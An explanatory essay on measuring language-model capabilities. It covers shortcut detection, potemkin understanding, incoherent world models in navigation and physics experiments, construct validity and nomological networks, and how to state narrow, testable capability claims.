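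Questions without answer options reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a string. When the strings became too long for the models to count, many of the wrong answers were round numbers. If a test used only strings of 100, 200 and 300 items, such guesses could be scored as correct counts, so tests should also include lengths such as 187.

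A shortcut is a method that works on the usual items but not in general. An evaluator can expose one by altering an item so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses "trap" versions of problems, many of which the standard method no longer fits. The researchers worked out in advance which number each shortcut would produce. They tested nine configurations of models and settings on traps whose original version the model had solved. Failure rates ranged from 3% to 36% and were higher for weaker models. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the predicted wrong answer, which is strong evidence of a shortcut because random slips would rarely produce the same number.

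### Scores that are too low

A weak prompt, too few tokens or a missing tool can hide a capability. Evaluators can check for this by improving one of these conditions and repeating the test. If the score rises, the first score was too low. If it doesn't, the model may still have the capability, because nobody can try every prompt.

Evaluators who try several prompts to avoid underestimating a model should choose among them on separate practice items. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. On a test of 100 items, each score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average, so reporting it would overestimate the model's success rate.

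Dai and Fan tested whether a shortage of tokens explained the counting failures. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact count most of the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models, turning reasoning on typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Sixteen of the reasoning configurations had run out of tokens, and quadrupling their limit raised their capacity by a median of only a dozen items, though for ten of them the new test still gave only a bound on capacity.

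A short program could count these strings without error, but a model with a code tool still has to get the string into the program. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string into a tool call, both made mistakes beyond a few hundred items. A harness that stored the string as a file would avoid this problem, so "with tools" is too vague a description of the test conditions.

### Defining a concept and then using it

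A model can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were only facades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. They generated examples that met given conditions, such as a game in which a certain player has a dominant strategy. They also edited examples, such as a haiku with a missing section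 that they had to complete.

The "potemkin rate" is based on the share of these answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. Classification has only two possible answers, so the researchers applied the correction for chance described above to its error rate, doubling it so that random guessing gives a rate of 1.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
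| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Based on these results, Mancoridis and colleagues question the use of human exams to test models. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly, so asking for either a definition or a haiku reveals the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A keystone for people is also valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways. If a model can define a haiku correctly and still write one with the wrong number of syllables, asking for the definition is not a keystone for that model.

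Exam scores are still meaningful under this argument. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. They question whether the score also shows that the model can use the same knowledge in other ways.

They also tested consistency by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini in under 2%. Consistency did not guarantee correct use, though. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, but its error rate on editing was higher, at 52% compared with 36%.

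#### Criticisms and a later test

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show that a person understands the concept either. It also criticizes the lack of a human baseline. Both objections are sound. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. Experts labeled 40 Reddit posts for psychological biases, and other careful readers might disagree with some of the labels. If people disagreed with 15% of them, a model's 28% error rate would be much less surprising.

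The post's complaint about doubled figures is weaker, because doubling is a reasonable correction for questions with two possible answers and the researchers state that they used it. The post then halves all the rates, including those for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so its figure of 20% for these tasks should be 40%.

To address the concern about definitions, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct classifications as part of the keystone, but this improved later performance only modestly. However, a model counted as having understood a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who answers each question correctly 90% of the time would pass this test only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

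The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a related gap between identifying what people know or believe and predicting what they will do. For example, a model may recognize that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will complain before buying it. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified what characters knew or believed in 99.4% of cases, but answered only 27.5% of questions about their behavior correctly. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the models, so the score for identifying knowledge and beliefs overstates the ability to predict behavior. Help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, so the behavior score partly understates what a model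 can do with help.

### Correct directions from an incoherent map

A model can also give correct answers when its picture of the subject is inconsistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to give directions in Manhattan, which they represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and directions such as "east" and "north". One model learned from the shortest routes between points where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from random routes, which included many turns an efficient driver would avoid.

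Both models did very well on the usual tests. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points. But checking one turn at a time is a weak test. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

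The researchers therefore tested the models for consistency. Two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead, however they got there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for treating such cases alike, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the second model's directions, some streets pointed in impossible directions. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a map much closer to the real one.

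In a final test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

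The shortest routes in the training data average roughly 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of routes of that length would have no detour, which is close to the model's 66% success rate. A single detour therefore probably made the model fail in most cases.

The second model's map was also incoherent, but the model coped with frequent detours. Evaluators can use an inconsistency to identify where a model might fail, but they have to test it in that situation to find out whether it does.

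Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in chatbots. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

#### Planets and family trees

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They looked for a formula that described the model's force predictions and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance.

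Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the model received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors. They gave their own model ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to make it more stable. With a long record of earlier positions, this model predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

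This result shows that such models can learn the law, but the researchers knew which restriction would help. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one. A scientist looking for an unknown law might not know that.

Training also affects which questions about people a model can answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained language models on family relationships from the online database Wikidata, with the people renamed, to see which unstated facts they could infer. With sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models almost never identified grandparents correctly, but with "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they did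 so 73% of the time.

The second wording nearly states the answer, so part of the gain comes from a shortcut. In an artificial version of the task, removing this shortcut lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, while models trained on the first wording failed with or without it. Neither wording taught models to infer children from parents. The planet and family experiments both show that a failure can depend on a detail of training, so evaluators should repeat these tests on new models instead of assuming old results still apply.

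### What construct validity requires

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The ability is called a construct because nobody can observe it directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table applies them to an imaginary benchmark of "tax reasoning".

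| Evidence | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the main kinds of tax problem, and models have not seen them in training |
| Concurrent | Models rank similarly on another well-made benchmark of tax reasoning |
| Criterion | Models with higher scores fill in real tax forms more accurately |
| Convergent | Scores rise with abilities that theory links to reasoning, such as working memory |
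| Discriminant | Scores are unrelated to abilities that theory separates from it, such as emotional intelligence |

Benchmarks can fail these checks even when their names suggest a simple ability. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied tests of coreference resolution, the ability to tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". The benchmarks used conflicting definitions of coreference and ranked models differently, so a high score on one was weak evidence of a general ability to follow references. The ADeLe researchers examined 20 benchmarks and found that none met their conditions for testing only the intended abilities.

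### The case for a network of relations

Freiesleben argues that a claim about a broad capability needs a "nomological network", an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. The network is a set of expectations about which tasks belong to a capability and how it relates to other capabilities. Reasoning, for example, might include continuing a sequence, solving logical syllogisms and planning, and should improve as working memory does. Researchers should write down these expectations before they build a benchmark, then compare them with the scores of many models.

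Freiesleben prefers this approach to two alternatives. The first requires that the ability exist inside the model and cause its scores, but so far researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviors, such as addition. The second is about whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores, but it offers little guidance on what "reasoning" means.

When scores don't fit the network of expected relations between capabilities, the cause can be unclear. For example, if models do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory, the benchmark may be faulty, or the expected relation between the two may not hold for models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because the design of AI benchmarks is less mature than that of psychological tests.

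Freiesleben proposes starting from a theory of human abilities, partly because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" the same way for models as they do for each other. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mancoridis and colleagues. If models make different kinds of mistakes from people, their abilities may also be related in different ways, and a good benchmark could appear faulty when judged against a theory of human abilities. Freiesleben accepts that the network of abilities for models may eventually differ from the human one.

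Kearns argues that differences in model size can make unrelated skills appear correlated. This makes it too easy to pass the convergent check, which requires tests of the same skill to correlate, and too hard to pass the discriminant check, which requires tests of different skills not to correlate strongly. Evaluators should therefore look for correlations that remain after accounting for size or general capability.

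Dai and Fan propose that counting tests "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary to which every earlier step contributes. Counting capacity was related to METR's time horizon even after they controlled for general capability. Its relation to knowledge and coding benchmarks was weak or disappeared with the same control. This is what one would expect if counting tested something that matters in long tasks.

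The interpretation is less certain because the format of the task can change a model's score. One leading model could count up to 89 repetitions of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with a different separator. Still, in a comparison of 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models explained 77% of the variation and differences between formats only 6%. Dai and Fan do not claim that counting well is necessary or sufficient for doing long jobs.

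A narrow claim needs less support. A company that wants to know how often a model fills in a particular tax form correctly can test it on a representative sample of those forms. It needs a network only if it treats the result as evidence of a wider ability.

### When "reasoning" claims as much as "understanding"

The reasons for preferring claims about capability to claims about understanding are much weaker if the capability has a name like "reasoning". A score of 92% on a reasoning benchmark is a precise measure of performance on the benchmark's items, but not of reasoning ability. Readers may infer that the model can also plan a project or spot a flaw in an argument, as they might for a person with the same score.

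People also disagree about what counts as reasoning, as the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* showed. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the step-by-step output of current models is a kind of reasoning, and compares it to the quick, experience-based judgments people often make. Someone who uses the word only for following rules reliably can reject this without disputing any test result. Using "understanding" instead does not make a claim easier to test, because people disagree about that word too. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa says there is "definitely no consensus" about it.

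### One claim written both ways

An invented example shows what does make a claim easier to test. The loose version is "The model is good at financial reasoning." A well-specified version is:

*The model correctly answered 264 of 300 questions about figures in annual reports, or 88% (95% interval 84–92%). Each question takes an accountant 10 to 30 minutes and needs three figures from different parts of the report. The reports were up to 100,000 tokens long and appeared after the model's training. A program compared each answer with a figure that two accountants had agreed on. The model had one attempt, a fixed prompt, a code tool and up to 20,000 output tokens.*

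Each detail narrows the claim by excluding something that the loose version seems to cover.

| Detail | What the claim no longer covers |
|---|---|
| Task: questions about figures in annual reports | Advice on whether to buy the shares |
| Difficulty: 10 to 30 minutes for an accountant | An audit that takes several days |
| Length: up to 100,000 tokens | Ten years of reports in one input |
| Grader: a match with an agreed figure | Whether the explanation would satisfy a client |
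| Elicitation: one attempt with a code tool | The model without a code tool |

The longer version leaves out the word "reasoning", and the evaluator can test whether to include it. Suppose the model finds a single figure correctly 96% of the time. If errors are independent, it will find all three about 88% of the time (0.96³). Failures to find figures could then explain all of its mistakes, so the test would show little about how well it combines them. To measure that separately, the evaluator can give the model the three correct figures and ask only for the final answer.

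The evaluator can also widen the claim by changing one condition at a time. For example, the same model could answer 100 similar questions about reports of 400,000 tokens. If it gets 85 right, the result is consistent with no decline, but also with a drop of several points. If it gets 60 right, the claim should stay limited to 100,000 tokens.
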